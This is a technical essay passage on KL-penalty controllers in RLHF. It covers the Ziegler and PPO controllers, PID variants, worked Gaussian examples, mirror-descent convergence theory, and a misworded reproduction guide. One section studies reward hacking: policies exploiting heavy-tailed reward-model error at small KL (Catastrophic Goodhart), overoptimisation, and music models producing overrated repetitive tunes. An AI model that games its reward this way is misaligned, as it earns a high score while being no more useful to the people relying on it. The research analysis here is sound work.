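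Suppose β starts at 0.15 and the KL would settle at its target if β were 0.30. A truly proportional rule, log β = log 0.15 + 0.1 · e, holds β at 0.30 only while the error e stays at 6.9, when the KL is nearly eight times the target. This rule can never settle at the target, because β returns to 0.15 when the error is zero. The Ziegler controller keeps raising β while the KL is too high and stops changing it only when the error is zero, so given enough time it can remove a steady error completely.

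The controller also works only if the policy still responds to changes in β. The released code reduces the learning rate to zero over the run, so late changes in β barely move the policy. If the KL is still off target near the end, it may stay off target while β keeps rising or falling.

Integral control also brings delay and overshoot, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed for a closely related problem. They trained simulated robots to reach goals while keeping a cost, such as the number of collisions with hazards, below a limit. The standard method multiplies the cost by a coefficient λ and updates it by

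λ ← max( 0, λ + K_I · (cost − limit) ).

Stooke and colleagues pointed out that this is integral control. λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has returned to the limit. By then the penalty is stronger than necessary, so the cost keeps falling, and λ starts to decrease only once the cost is below the limit. The cost and λ therefore oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. They saw such oscillations, or overshoot followed by slow settling, in most of the environments they tried.

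A larger K_I made the oscillations smaller, but it also made λ swing between extremes, and the robots earned less reward. A PID controller fixed this by adding two terms to the integral one. The proportional term responds directly to the present error and damps the oscillations. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising, so it can strengthen the penalty before the cost reaches the limit. The integral term is still needed to remove the steady error. Adding the proportional term reduced violations over a wide range of K_I while keeping rewards high.

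Others have not always found the extra terms useful. *Saute RL* (2022) compared the PID method with a standard multiplier method built on TRPO and found no significant difference in performance, even after considerable tuning. This suggests that the benefit depends on the setting, but it does not refute the earlier result, because the tasks and underlying algorithms differed.

These experiments concern safety costs, but the reasoning carries over to reference KL because there, too, a coefficient accumulates past errors and the policy responds to it with a delay. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, applies PID control directly to a KL coefficient. At each update, the rule multiplies β by 1 plus a correction. The correction is the sum of the current error times K_p (the proportional gain), the running sum of errors times K_i (the integral gain), and the change in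 error since the previous update times K_d (the derivative gain). The rule limits both the running sum and β. The target is 0.15 nats per token, and the paper reports quicker settling and less overshoot than with "pure proportional updates".

The names of the terms are again misleading. Because the rule multiplies the previous β, every term accumulates in log β. The K_p term therefore acts as integral control, as in the Ziegler controller. The differences in the K_d term add up to the current error minus the first one, so this "derivative" term acts as proportional control. It is probably what damps the oscillations.

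### Targets of 6, 8 and 10 nats

Ziegler and colleagues first tested their method on a known reward, the score that a classifier trained on Amazon reviews gave a continuation for how positive it was. Simulated labellers always chose the continuation with the highest score. A reward model needed 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices before training on it worked as well as training on the classifier itself. These runs used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, five seeds per setting and a target of 8 nats. Without a common target, a reward model trained on more choices could have seemed better simply because its policy had moved further from ρ.

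Because the reward was known, they could also estimate the best possible score at each reference KL. They sampled many continuations from ρ, weighted each by exp(r/β), and repeated this for different values of β. After training on 2 million continuations, the amount used in the main experiments, the policies scored well below this optimum at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. A KL target therefore sets how far the policy moves from ρ, but doesn't determine how much reward it earns at that distance.

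Scores continued to rise at larger KLs, while the text became less natural. At those KLs, the researchers could no longer estimate the ideal curve because it would have taken too many samples. As a rough guide, reweighting samples from ρ to imitate a policy K nats away takes on the order of e^K samples, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats and nearly 500 million at 20.

For the style tasks with human labels, the targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive text. The released code sets 6 for both. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the original in 88 per cent of cases for positive text and 86 per cent for descriptive text. They also preferred the positive-text model to one trained on the Amazon classifier in 77 per cent of cases. These results show that the whole method works, but the experiments did not test whether the controller improves it,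 because they did not compare an adaptive β with a fixed one.

The summarisation runs kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, so the reference KL had no set target. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71 per cent of the sentences in Reddit summaries and 98 per cent in news summaries. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to the labels, since copying is an easy way to be accurate and labellers may have checked for it as a shortcut for judging accuracy.

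The reproduction was less successful on summarisation. In one sample from the guide, the model answered a Reddit post by repeating "We're dating now" again and again. The reward model scored this 2.09. The sample's log-ratio was 19.45 nats, but the penalty reduced the score by only about 0.6 points, to 1.50, which implies a β of 0.03.

A KL target from one task may not suit another. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the write-up that accompanies the music patch, describes the released KL settings as far too harsh for folk tunes, preventing exploration. The patch raises the target from 6 nats to 25 and lowers the starting β from 0.15 to 0.02. But it also lengthens the responses from 24 tokens to 256, so the allowance per token falls from 0.25 nats to about 0.1. The original target would have left about 0.02 nats per token.

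Ziegler and colleagues trained with PPO2, an OpenAI implementation of clipped PPO, so clipping was active in all of these experiments. Clipping limited each update, while the KL penalty limited the policy's total distance from ρ. Clipping also slows the policy's response to a new β, which adds to the delay in the controller's loop.

### Can a fixed distance stop reward exploitation?

One purpose of the penalty was to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a small reference KL does not protect against some kinds of reward error.

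They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true usefulness and X is the reward model's error. The key property of X is how often it takes extreme values when the reference model writes the text. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a familiar example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

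If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any reward M and any KL ε, however small, some policy has a mean reward above M and a reference KL below ε. The proof uses a policy that behaves like the reference model nearly all the time and very rarely produces a response with an enormous reward.

A numerical case shows how this works. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, which gives a mean of 1.5. Now raise the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 in 100. The mean reward climbs to 16.5, and the KL is only

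0.01 · log( 0.01 / 10⁻⁹ ) + 0.99 · log( 0.99 / (1 − 10⁻⁹) ) ≈ 0.15 nats.

Giving outputs with rewards above 100,000 a total probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the mean by the same amount, but the KL drops to 0.0024 nats. If scores are normally distributed with variance 1, the largest possible gain at 0.15 nats is about 0.55. If the enormous rewards come from X and not V, the policy gets a very high average score from the reward model but is no more useful than the model it started from.

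In Ziegler et al.'s controller, a target of 6 nats leaves ample room for a policy that exploits the reward. If the policy did so at 0.15 nats, it would be far below the target, so the controller would lower β. Kwa and colleagues think that targeting a fixed KL would likely leave true usefulness close to the reference model's. They argue informally that once the policy has started to exploit errors, it gains more by making the exploits more extreme and giving up some quality elsewhere than by keeping the quality and exploiting less often. The theorem shows only that bad policies with a small KL exist, not that training will find them.

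The objection also depends on heavy tails, and the paper's own tests found little sign of them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from the larger reward model. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1 per cent of the time would have a KL of over 13 nats, for a gain in mean reward of only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out better ones.

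When errors are light-tailed, a bounded KL limits the mean reward a policy can reach. If the errors are also independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero makes the optimal policy's usefulness grow without bound. A designer can guarantee light tails by capping the reward, but for a task such as trading shares, a cap would hide the large gains and losses that matter most.

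Light tails alone are not enough, however, because the independence condition probably fails in practice. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that training too hard against a learned reward eventually made the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the responses a reward model overrates most are often bad in other ways too. The folk-tune experiments are consistent with this. Even with a KL target, the model produced repetitive tunes that the reward model overrated, and the write-up's rating script needed a long blacklist of them.

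## A worked example: what each controller holds steady and what it leaves free

The robot and GPT-2 experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of penalising one divergence instead of the other. A model with a single adjustable parameter can isolate that effect and is simple enough to solve by hand, though it is only an illustration.

The policy picks a number x from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean μ, and training can change only μ. The reference model is the same distribution with mean 0, and training starts there. Picking x earns a reward of g·x, with g positive, so the expected reward is gμ and a higher mean always earns more. The KL divergence between two such policies is half the squared difference of their means:

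KL = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2.

The KL divergence between the two policies is the same in both directions here. The example assumes that each update exactly maximizes its objective, which real updates do not do.

### A reference penalty alone

With a coefficient β_ref on reference KL, training maximises

J(μ) = gμ − β_ref · μ²/2.

The slope of J is g − β_ref · μ, so the mean rests at μ = g/β_ref, where the slopes of the reward and penalty cancel. A target of 8 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues used in their runs with simulated labellers, requires μ²/2 = 8, so the mean rests at 4 and β_ref is g/4. Fixing the variance at 1 does not exclude the optimum, because the exponentially tilted optimum for this reward is a normal distribution with variance 1.

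Now suppose every reward doubles. With β_ref fixed, the mean's resting point moves from 4 to 8 and the reference KL rises from 8 nats to 32. The Ziegler controller would instead raise β_ref until it had also doubled, which would bring the mean back to 4.

The target does not limit how fast the policy reaches it. An exact optimiser moves the mean from 0 to 4 in the first update, which is a step KL of 8 nats. The batch contains little evidence to support such a large step, because a policy with mean 0 picks a number above 4 only about once in 32,000 draws, while the new policy does so half the time.

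The target also doesn't determine whether the policy's mean is 4 or −4, since both are 8 nats from the reference. If the policy jumped from 4 to −4, the reference KL would be 8 nats before and after, but the step KL would be 8²/2 = 32 nats. With g positive, the jump would lower expected reward by 8g, so the optimiser would not make it. If a bug reversed the sign of the reward, however, the resting point would move to −4, and the controller would not counteract the move because the reference KL is 8 nats at both ends.

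A policy with several adjustable means has even more freedom, because the policies 8 nats from the reference form a circle or sphere of radius 4. Moving a quarter turn around it produces a step KL of 16 nats.

### A step penalty alone

Now put a coefficient β_step on step KL instead. Starting from a mean of μ_t, the update chooses the new mean m that maximises

g·m − β_step · (m − μ_t)²/2.

Setting the slope to zero gives m = μ_t + g/β_step, so every update moves the mean by g/β_step. A target of 0.02 nats requires a step of 0.2, so β_step = 5g. That target is realistic, because the first update of clipped PPO that Schulman and colleagues plotted on Hopper ended about 0.02 nats from the starting policy.

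If the rewards doubled, one update would move the mean by 0.4, giving a step KL of 0.08 nats. The PPO controller would then double β_step, and the next update would move the mean by 0.2 again.

This controller leaves the total distance free. Because a higher mean always earns more, every step goes the same way, and after T updates the mean is 0.2T. The reference KL is then

(0.2T)² / 2 = 0.02T².

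The KL from the starting policy reaches 8 nats after 20 updates and 200 nats after 100. The KLs of the first 20 individual updates sum to only 0.4 nats. KL grows with the square of the distance, so the KLs of individual updates don't add up to the KL from the starting policy.

The reference KL depends on whether the steps point in the same direction. If they were uncorrelated, the average squared distance would grow by 0.04 per update, so the average reference KL would be 0.02T and would reach 8 nats after about 400 updates. If the steps alternated between up and down, the policy would return to the reference after every second update. After 100 updates with a step KL of 0.02 nats, the reference KL could therefore be 0 nats if the steps alternate, about 2 nats on average if they are uncorrelated, or 200 nats if they all point the same way.

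The drift never ends here because the reward is linear, but it may end with a real reward. If the expected reward peaked at some mean c, a policy with mean c would stay there for any value of β_step. The step penalty can delay the policy's arrival at c but does not change c.

Each step-penalised update multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(g·x/β_step) and rescales them. After T updates the total factor is exp(T·g·x/β_step), the same factor that a single reference penalty with coefficient β_step/T would produce. Twenty updates with β_step = 5g therefore end exactly where a reference penalty of g/4 would hold the policy. Stopping early can substitute for a reference penalty, but the equivalent coefficient shrinks with every further update, reaching g/20 after 100 updates.

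### Both penalties at once

A run with both penalties chooses m to maximise

g·m − β_ref · m²/2 − β_step · (m − μ_t)²/2.

The slope is zero when g − β_ref · m − β_step · (m − μ_t) = 0. Solving for m gives

μ_{t+1} = (g + β_step · μ_t) / (β_ref + β_step).

With β_ref = g/4 and β_step = 5g, the g cancels:

μ_{t+1} = (4 + 20μ_t) / 21.

Putting μ_t = 4 into the right-hand side gives 4, so the resting point has not moved. Subtracting both sides from 4 gives the distance still to go:

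4 − μ_{t+1} = (20/21) · (4 − μ_t).

Each update removes one twenty-first of the remaining distance, so the distance halves in about 14 updates. The reference KL under the three arrangements is as follows.

| Updates | Reference penalty alone | Step penalty alone | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 nats | 0.02 nats | 0.018 nats |
| 20 | 8 nats | 8 nats | 3.1 nats |
| 100 | 8 nats | 200 nats | 7.9 nats |

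The reference term determines where the policy settles, and the step term affects how quickly it gets there. Doubling β_step to 10g leaves the resting point at 4 but increases the halving time to about 28 updates. Doubling β_ref to g/2 moves the resting point to 2.

The roles overlap somewhat because β_ref also affects the speed. At g/2, the remaining distance halves in about 7 updates instead of 14, mainly because the policy has less far to go. The first step hardly changes, shrinking from 0.19 to 0.18.

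### Letting the controllers run

Now the PPO controller adjusts β_step, starting from 5g with a target of 0.02 nats, while β_ref stays at g/4. The resting point stays at 4. As the policy nears that point, its steps shrink, the step KL drops below the band around the target, and the controller halves β_step. Because the band is narrow, β_step sometimes alternates between two values along the way. The mean comes within 0.1 of the resting point after 22 updates, compared with 76 when both coefficients were fixed.

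Near the end, a step of 0.02 nats would take the policy past its destination, so its steps stay smaller than that and the controller keeps halving β_step towards zero. This is harmless when updates are exact, but in a noisy run it would remove the step penalty just when noise was causing most of the policy's movement.

The Ziegler controller behaves differently because it changes the KL at which the policy settles. Suppose β_step is fixed at 5g and the controller adjusts β_ref to target a KL of 8 nats, with the original paper's gain of 0.1. Even if β_ref starts at the right value, g/4, the controller lowers it while the KL is below target. By the time the KL reaches 8 nats, after 33 updates, β_ref is 0.13g, little more than half the right value. The KL keeps rising to 12.9 nats at update 55 before it falls. With both coefficients fixed, it would have approached 8 nats from below without passing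 it.

Later swings around the target last about 65 updates each, and their size halves roughly every 36 updates. The step penalty causes much of this by making the policy slow to follow a new β_ref. Without the penalty, the mean would move straight to g/β_ref at every update, and small errors would shrink without swinging.

### The general theory behind destination and speed

The same split appears in theory that isn't limited to normal distributions. The step-penalised update is a case of mirror descent, an optimisation method that repeatedly maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current point. When the points are policies and the penalty is a KL divergence, this gives a step penalty with the new policy as the first argument of the KL.

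The PPO paper put the previous policy first in the KL divergence, but Hsu and colleagues note that theoretical work on PPO has focused on the reverse order because of its link to mirror descent. The convergence theory covers the 100-action problem on which clipping often got stuck. Clipping still failed in 15 per cent of runs when Hsu and colleagues cut the learning rate a hundredfold.

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, worked out what each kind of penalty does to the problem being solved. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, with states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states. If training subtracts a fixed convex function of the policy, such as β times the KL from a fixed reference, the problem has a new and unique best policy. That policy can earn less of the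 original reward than the original optimum, but the loss is at most

(U − L) / (1 − γ),

where U and L are the largest and smallest possible penalties and γ is the discount factor. Take 100 actions, a uniform reference and β = 0.1. The penalty then lies between 0 and 0.1 · log 100 ≈ 0.46. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 4.6, out of a maximum return of 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound is loose, but it does not shrink with more training, because the penalty has changed the destination.

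A penalty on divergence from the previous policy leaves the original optimum unchanged. Geist and colleagues proved that, with exact computation, the average shortfall from that optimum over K iterations shrinks in proportion to 1/K. For the same 100 actions, starting from a uniform policy and value estimates of zero, their bound is about 1,850/K. The bound applies to the average over iterations, and therefore to the best policy found so far, but not necessarily to the last one. They left combining this penalty with a fixed penalty for later work.

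Vieillard and colleagues studied the combination a year later in *Leverage the Average* (2020). They first showed that a KL penalty to the previous policy implicitly averages the q-functions, the estimates of how much total reward each action leads to. As in the Gaussian example, each update is a multiplication. It divides the latest estimate by the coefficient and multiplies the policy by the exponential of the result. The current policy therefore depends on the sum of all estimates so far, and errors in different estimates can cancel.

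They also analysed a step penalty with coefficient λ combined with an entropy bonus with coefficient τ. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, so τ corresponds to β_ref and λ to β_step. With both terms, the policy follows a moving average in which older estimates gradually lose weight. τ affects the limit, while the speed depends on λ/(λ+τ). In the Gaussian example this ratio is 5/5.25, or 20/21, and the remaining distance is multiplied by it at each step.

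Averaging matters when the reward signal is noisy. Suppose each update in the Gaussian example estimates g with an independent error whose standard deviation is half of g. Under the reference penalty alone, with β_ref fixed at g/4, the mean varies around 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The reference KL then averages 10 nats, and the KL between successive policies averages 4 nats. Adding the step penalty reduces the standard deviation of the mean to 0.31 and lowers the average reference KL to 8.05 nats.

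Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, has both terms in its basic update. As *NashDreamer* (2026) writes it, the new policy minimises

−⟨Q, π⟩ + α · KL(π‖π_mag) + (1/η) · KL(π‖π_t).

Here ⟨Q, π⟩ is the expected value of the policy's actions, and π_mag, the "magnet", is a reference policy. The coefficient α corresponds to β_ref and 1/η to β_step. Sokota and colleagues designed the method for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and for ordinary reinforcement learning. In these games, a learner without a magnet can circle around the solution without settling. With a fixed magnet and suitable fixed coefficients, the policies converge geometrically to the solution of the penalised game, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. A cleverer opponent can still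 exploit these policies to some degree, because they solve the penalised game rather than the original one.

A reference term can also speed up convergence in problems with no opponent. For a class of control problems without randomness, *Mirror Descent for Deterministic Optimal Control* (2026) proves that the error after n updates shrinks like 1/n with the step term alone and geometrically with a fixed regulariser added. The faster convergence is to the regularised optimum, so part of the gain comes from changing which solution the method converges to.

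### Guarantees that assume a fixed β

These convergence results all hold the coefficients fixed, so none of them covers the PPO controller or the Ziegler controller. Geist and colleagues use the same penalty function at every iteration, *Leverage the Average* keeps λ and τ constant, and the result for magnetic mirror descent fixes α, η and the magnet.

The fixed coefficient does real work in the proofs. In the analysis of a step penalty by Geist and colleagues, each update contributes a difference of the form

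β · [ KL(π*‖π_k) − KL(π*‖π_{k+1}) ],

where π* is the best policy. Summed over many updates, the intermediate terms cancel and leave at most β times the starting divergence. Dividing this by the number of updates gives a quantity that goes to zero. If β changes between updates, the terms no longer cancel. Each change leaves a remainder equal to the change in β times the current divergence from π*. Reductions in β make the bound smaller and increases make it larger, and an adaptive controller may raise β any number of times.

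*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) studies games with several players and uses both penalties in its update. Its proof relies on a similar cancellation of the reference KL terms, which again requires a constant coefficient.

A changing β can also break a condition on the step size. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) treats training on preferences as a game between policies, each trying to produce the response that people prefer. With a fixed reference coefficient β and a fixed step size η, it proves that

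KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π*‖π_t),

where π* is now the equilibrium of the penalised game. Matching the coefficients to the Gaussian example again gives a factor of 20/21. But the argument needs ηβ + η/(4β) to be no more than 1. At β = 0.1 this allows η up to 0.38, and at β = 0.01 only up to 0.04. A controller that cut β tenfold would therefore leave the guarantee behind unless something also reduced η.

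*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts magnetic mirror descent to RLHF, periodically replaces the magnet, and proves convergence to the equilibrium of the original, unpenalised game. *NashDreamer* overlooks this result when it reports that no convergence results are known for switching the magnet. It also reports none for gradually changing the magnet's coefficient.

However, replacing the reference removes the fixed limit on total distance. If the current policy in the Gaussian example became the new reference each time it settled, the mean would settle at 4, then 8, then 12, and its KL from the original reference would be 8, 32 and 72 nats. The reference penalty would then act like a step penalty with much larger and less frequent steps.

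Most of this theory does not cover large language models, even with β fixed. *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) observes that most such results either assume a separate table entry for every state or place strong conditions on the set of policies the model can represent. *Leverage the Average* also assumes that each update solves its penalised problem exactly, whereas PPO takes a few gradient steps.

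Adaptive control can work without a convergence proof, and in the Gaussian example the Ziegler controller settles with its original gain of 0.1. But with a gain above 0.5, small swings around the target grow, whatever the target or step coefficient. The 20 per cent limit on the error keeps β from changing too fast, but the policy never settles. The same policy would have converged with any fixed positive β_ref.

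## A reproduction guide that names the wrong policy, and what its wording would do if built

In the worked example, each controller measured the same divergence that it penalised. The ICLR Blogposts guide to reproducing Ziegler et al.'s experiments describes a controller that would measure one divergence and penalise another. The guide's code for the Ziegler controller is correct, but the sentence introducing the code names the previous policy instead of the reference model.

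### The right code under the wrong description

Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra wrote the guide, which is reliable on most points. They rebuilt the sentiment and descriptiveness experiments in current software, and their learning curves nearly match those of OpenAI's original program. They list the controller's settings as an initial β of 0.15, a target of 6 nats and a horizon of 10,000.

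The reproduction guide says that β follows the KL "between the current policy and the previous policy" and changes when this KL leaves a "predefined target range".

Ziegler and colleagues compute the error from KL(π_t, ρ), where ρ is the original language model. PyTorch's documentation for *AdaptiveKLController*, which implements the same rule in the TorchRL library, cites both their paper and OpenAI's training script, and defines the input as the KL between "the newest policy and the initial policy". The OpenAI settings in gwern's patch also fit this, because they put the KL coefficient, the switch for adapting it and its target in a group named "rewards", and the learning rate and batch size in a group named "ppo".

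The Ziegler controller has no target range either, because β keeps changing unless the KL is exactly 6 nats.

The PPO controller uses both a previous policy and a target range, so Huang, Liu and von Werra probably mixed up the two rules. By "previous" they may have meant the policy before reinforcement learning began, which would make that half of the sentence right. But in PPO "previous policy" normally means the policy before the current update, and elsewhere in the guide they call the starting model the "original policy".

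The ICLR Blogposts guide first appeared on Hugging Face's blog in October 2023, and both versions contain the same erroneous sentence.

The code beneath the sentence is right, partly because it doesn't specify a policy. Its update function divides a number called `current` by the target and adjusts β, and the calling code determines which KL that number is. The reproduction almost certainly passes reference KL. If it had passed step KL, the penalty would soon have vanished, and the learning curves would probably not have matched OpenAI's.

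### When the penalty changes

The guide also contains a small numerical example of the KL penalty that could mislead a reader about timing. It splits the text "usually, he would" into four tokens and treats the first as the prompt and the other three as the response. At the start of training, the current policy and the reference model give these tokens the same log-probabilities, so the penalty is zero. After one gradient step the log-probabilities change, and Huang, Liu and von Werra write that the penalty changes too.

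The table shows their numbers. The last row applies Ziegler et al.'s formula with β = 0.15 and a whole-response score of 0.4, which the code adds at the final token.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −3.321 | −4.998 | −3.869 | −12.188 |
| Log-probability after one gradient step | −3.653 | −5.041 | −3.234 | −11.927 |
| Log-ratio | −0.332 | −0.043 | 0.635 | 0.261 |
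| Reward | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.305 | 0.361 |

In practice, no response receives these rewards at that moment, because the penalty is part of the reward and the software computes rewards once per batch, before the gradient steps. The guide's note on whitening, which rescales rewards and advantages to a standard spread, relies on this. When each pass over the batch uses a single minibatch, the note advises whitening them only once, because their values will not change. If the penalty changed after every gradient step, the rewards would change too. The Hugging Face version also says elsewhere that a larger log-ratio raises the penalty "in the next reward calculation".

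So the penalty on the first batch stays at zero through all four passes. The shift in log-probabilities affects the penalty only when the changed policy samples its next batch and the software compares those responses with the reference model.

The example also happens to use the only batch in which the two divergences are identical. Before the first update, the previous policy and the reference model are the same model, so the log-ratios in the table apply to both step KL and reference KL. The two divergences differ from the second batch onwards. When the software computes the rewards, the current policy is still identical to the previous one, so every log-ratio between them is zero and a step penalty computed then would never have any effect. This is another reason the penalty in Ziegler et al.'s reward has to use the reference model.

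The example also contains two errors that are easier to spot. The ICLR version omits a minus sign, so one log-probability appears as +3.3213, which implies a probability of about 28. Both versions also add β times the log-ratio to the score, although Ziegler and colleagues subtract it. With the printed sign, the response's reward would be 0.439 instead of 0.361, and the policy would gain reward by drifting. The guide's sample outputs use the correct sign, and one response with a score of −0.48 and a log-ratio of 11.37 nats has a total reward of −0.82.

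### Building the sentence as written

Suppose a programmer keeps the guide's penalty, which multiplies reference KL by β, but follows the guide's wording and uses step KL as the controller's input. The program measures step KL after the last gradient step on each batch. It uses the guide's settings and the batch size of 1,024 from the original paper's style tasks.

The outcome depends on how large a typical step is, and the Hugging Face version of the guide includes measurements from the first two epochs of training. The policy had moved by about 0.0004 nats per token with OpenAI's original TensorFlow software and about 0.0024 with PyTorch's version of the Adam optimiser, or 0.009 and 0.057 nats over a 24-token response. PyTorch's early steps are larger because the two versions of Adam handle a small stabilising constant differently.

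Take a step KL of 0.05 nats. The relative error is

0.05/6 − 1 = −0.992,

and the controller limits it to −0.2. Each update then multiplies β by

1 − 0.2 · 1,024/10,000 = 0.9795,

so β halves about every 34 updates. The released code uses batches of 512, which makes the decline half as fast.

| Updates | β with batches of 1,024 | β with batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 34 | 0.074 | 0.11 |
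| 100 | 0.019 | 0.054 |
| 335 | 0.00015 | 0.0048 |
| 1,953 (end of run) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

After 335 updates with the larger batch, about a sixth of the run, a response with a log-ratio of 100 nats would lose only 0.015 points of reward, so the reference penalty would effectively be gone. Clipping would still limit each update, but nothing would limit the policy's total distance from the original GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues expected a policy trained on the sentiment score without a KL constraint to produce incoherent text.

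The exact size of the step doesn't matter here, because β falls at its maximum rate whenever the measured KL is below 4.8 nats. Over 24 tokens, that is 0.2 nats per token, about 85 times the larger of the two measurements. The step in the guide's three-token example is far bigger than a real one, but β would still fall at its maximum rate. Half the example's mean squared log-ratio, a common estimate of a small KL, is 0.086 nats per token, or about 2 nats over 24 tokens.

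The correct controller also lowers β at the beginning of a run, but it raises β again once the policy's KL from the reference policy exceeds the target. In one of the guide's own runs, Huang, Liu and von Werra trained GPT-2 XL with PyTorch's Adam, and the metric `objective/kl` reached 17.5. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines a metric of the same name as the mean KL between the current policy and the reference policy. At 17.5 nats, the correct controller raises β as fast as it can. A controller that used step KL would almost certainly have been lowering β then, because it would raise β only if a single update moved the policy by more than 6 nats.

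### Why a smaller target does not repair it

A target of 6 nats is too large for step KL, but a smaller one wouldn't work either. Once a policy has settled, its step KL is zero, which is below any positive target. The controller then weakens the reference penalty, and the policy starts moving again.

The Gaussian example, with mean μ and expected reward gμ, shows how this plays out. This time each update is an ordinary gradient step, which moves the mean by

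η · (g − βμ),

where η is the learning rate and β multiplies reference KL. Let g = 1 and η = 0.3. A step-KL target of 0.02 nats corresponds to moving the mean by 0.2 per update. That requires 1 − βμ = 2/3, or

β = 1/(3μ).

The mean grows by 0.2 at every update, so β has to keep shrinking to hold the step KL at its target.

| Mean | Reference KL | β needed for a step KL of 0.02 nats |
|---|---|---|
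| 4 | 8 nats | 0.083 |
| 20 | 200 nats | 0.017 |
| 200 | 20,000 nats | 0.0017 |

This is the same endless drift that a step penalty alone produced in the worked example, even though the program's reward includes a reference penalty. The Ziegler controller can lower β by only about 2 per cent per update, so it would fall behind this schedule early on, which would delay the drift but not prevent it.

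If the target is above 0.045 nats, the policy cannot move fast enough to reach it, even when β is zero. Once the step KL is more than 20 per cent below the target, the controller lowers β by the same percentage at every update. A lower target slows the policy's drift but does not stop it.

Noise can cause the opposite failure. Gradients from a finite batch vary at random, so a real policy keeps moving a little even after it has settled. If this movement alone exceeds the target, the controller keeps raising β, because a stronger reference penalty changes where the policy settles but does not remove the noise. The policy ends up held at the reference model or, if β becomes large enough, starts to overshoot it in both directions. Even if the target happened to equal the movement from noise, that would not show that the policy was a sensible distance from the reference.

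### Giving reference KL to the PPO controller

The opposite mistake is to keep the PPO controller and its penalty on step KL but have the controller measure reference KL. With a target of 0.01 nats, the controller doubles β whenever the measured KL is above 0.015 nats. If training resumes from a saved model that is already 6 nats from its reference, the measured KL is 600 times the target, so β doubles after every update and is 1,024 times larger after ten.

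A stronger step penalty makes the policy move less but does not pull it back towards the reference model. In the Gaussian example with exact updates, the mean moves by g/β per update. If β is 5g when the controller first measures a reference KL of 6 nats, the following updates move the mean by 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, for a total of 0.2. The reference KL rises to 6.7 nats and stays there. Because it never falls, the controller keeps doubling β, which freezes the policy.

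A new run would fail sooner. It starts at the reference model, and with β at 5g the first update moves the mean by 0.2, which gives a reference KL of 0.02 nats. That is above the band, so β starts doubling immediately. The mean can never get past 0.4, which is only 0.08 nats from the reference, and training effectively ends after a handful of updates.

A target in the right range helps only a little. With a target of 6 nats, the PPO controller halves β while the reference KL is below 4 nats and doubles it above 9. From the same start, the mean moves by 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, which brings it to 3.0 and the KL to 4.5 nats. That KL is inside the band, so β stays the same, and the next update takes the mean to 4.6 and the KL to 10.6 nats. β then starts doubling, but the mean continues to 6.2 before it stops, with the KL at 19 nats, more than three times the target. The stopping point depends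 on how fast the policy was moving when it crossed the band, and the controller cannot bring it back.

### Four ways to pair measurement and penalty

The two original controllers and the two mistakes cover every combination of measured and penalised KL.

| Measured KL | Penalised KL | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Step | PPO controller | Updates stay near a chosen size, and the total distance is free |
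| Reference | Reference | Ziegler controller | The policy settles near a chosen total distance |
| Step | Reference | The guide's sentence, target 6 nats | β halves every 34 updates, and the reference penalty disappears |
| Reference | Step | PPO controller given reference KL of 6 nats, target 0.01 | β doubles every update, and the policy freezes |

A controller works only if some value of β can hold the measured KL at the target. Such a value usually exists when the measured and penalised KL are the same. In the third row, no fixed β keeps a converged policy changing at the target rate. In the fourth row, no β can bring the policy back once it has drifted past the target.

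The two mistakes would look different in a training log. If the controller measured step KL but the penalty used reference KL, β would fall along a straight line on a logarithmic plot while reference KL climbed. Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL curve during training and that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. They would notice this mistake only if they plotted reference KL, because step KL would look normal throughout. If the controller measured reference KL but the penalty used step KL, β would rise along a steep straight line while the reward and reference KL went flat.

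### Checking the wiring in LightRFT

LightRFT is a library for training models with reinforcement learning. The page for its KL controller, OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller*, describes the Ziegler rule's input only as the "Current KL divergence value". The class would accept either divergence, so the training program has to supply the right one.

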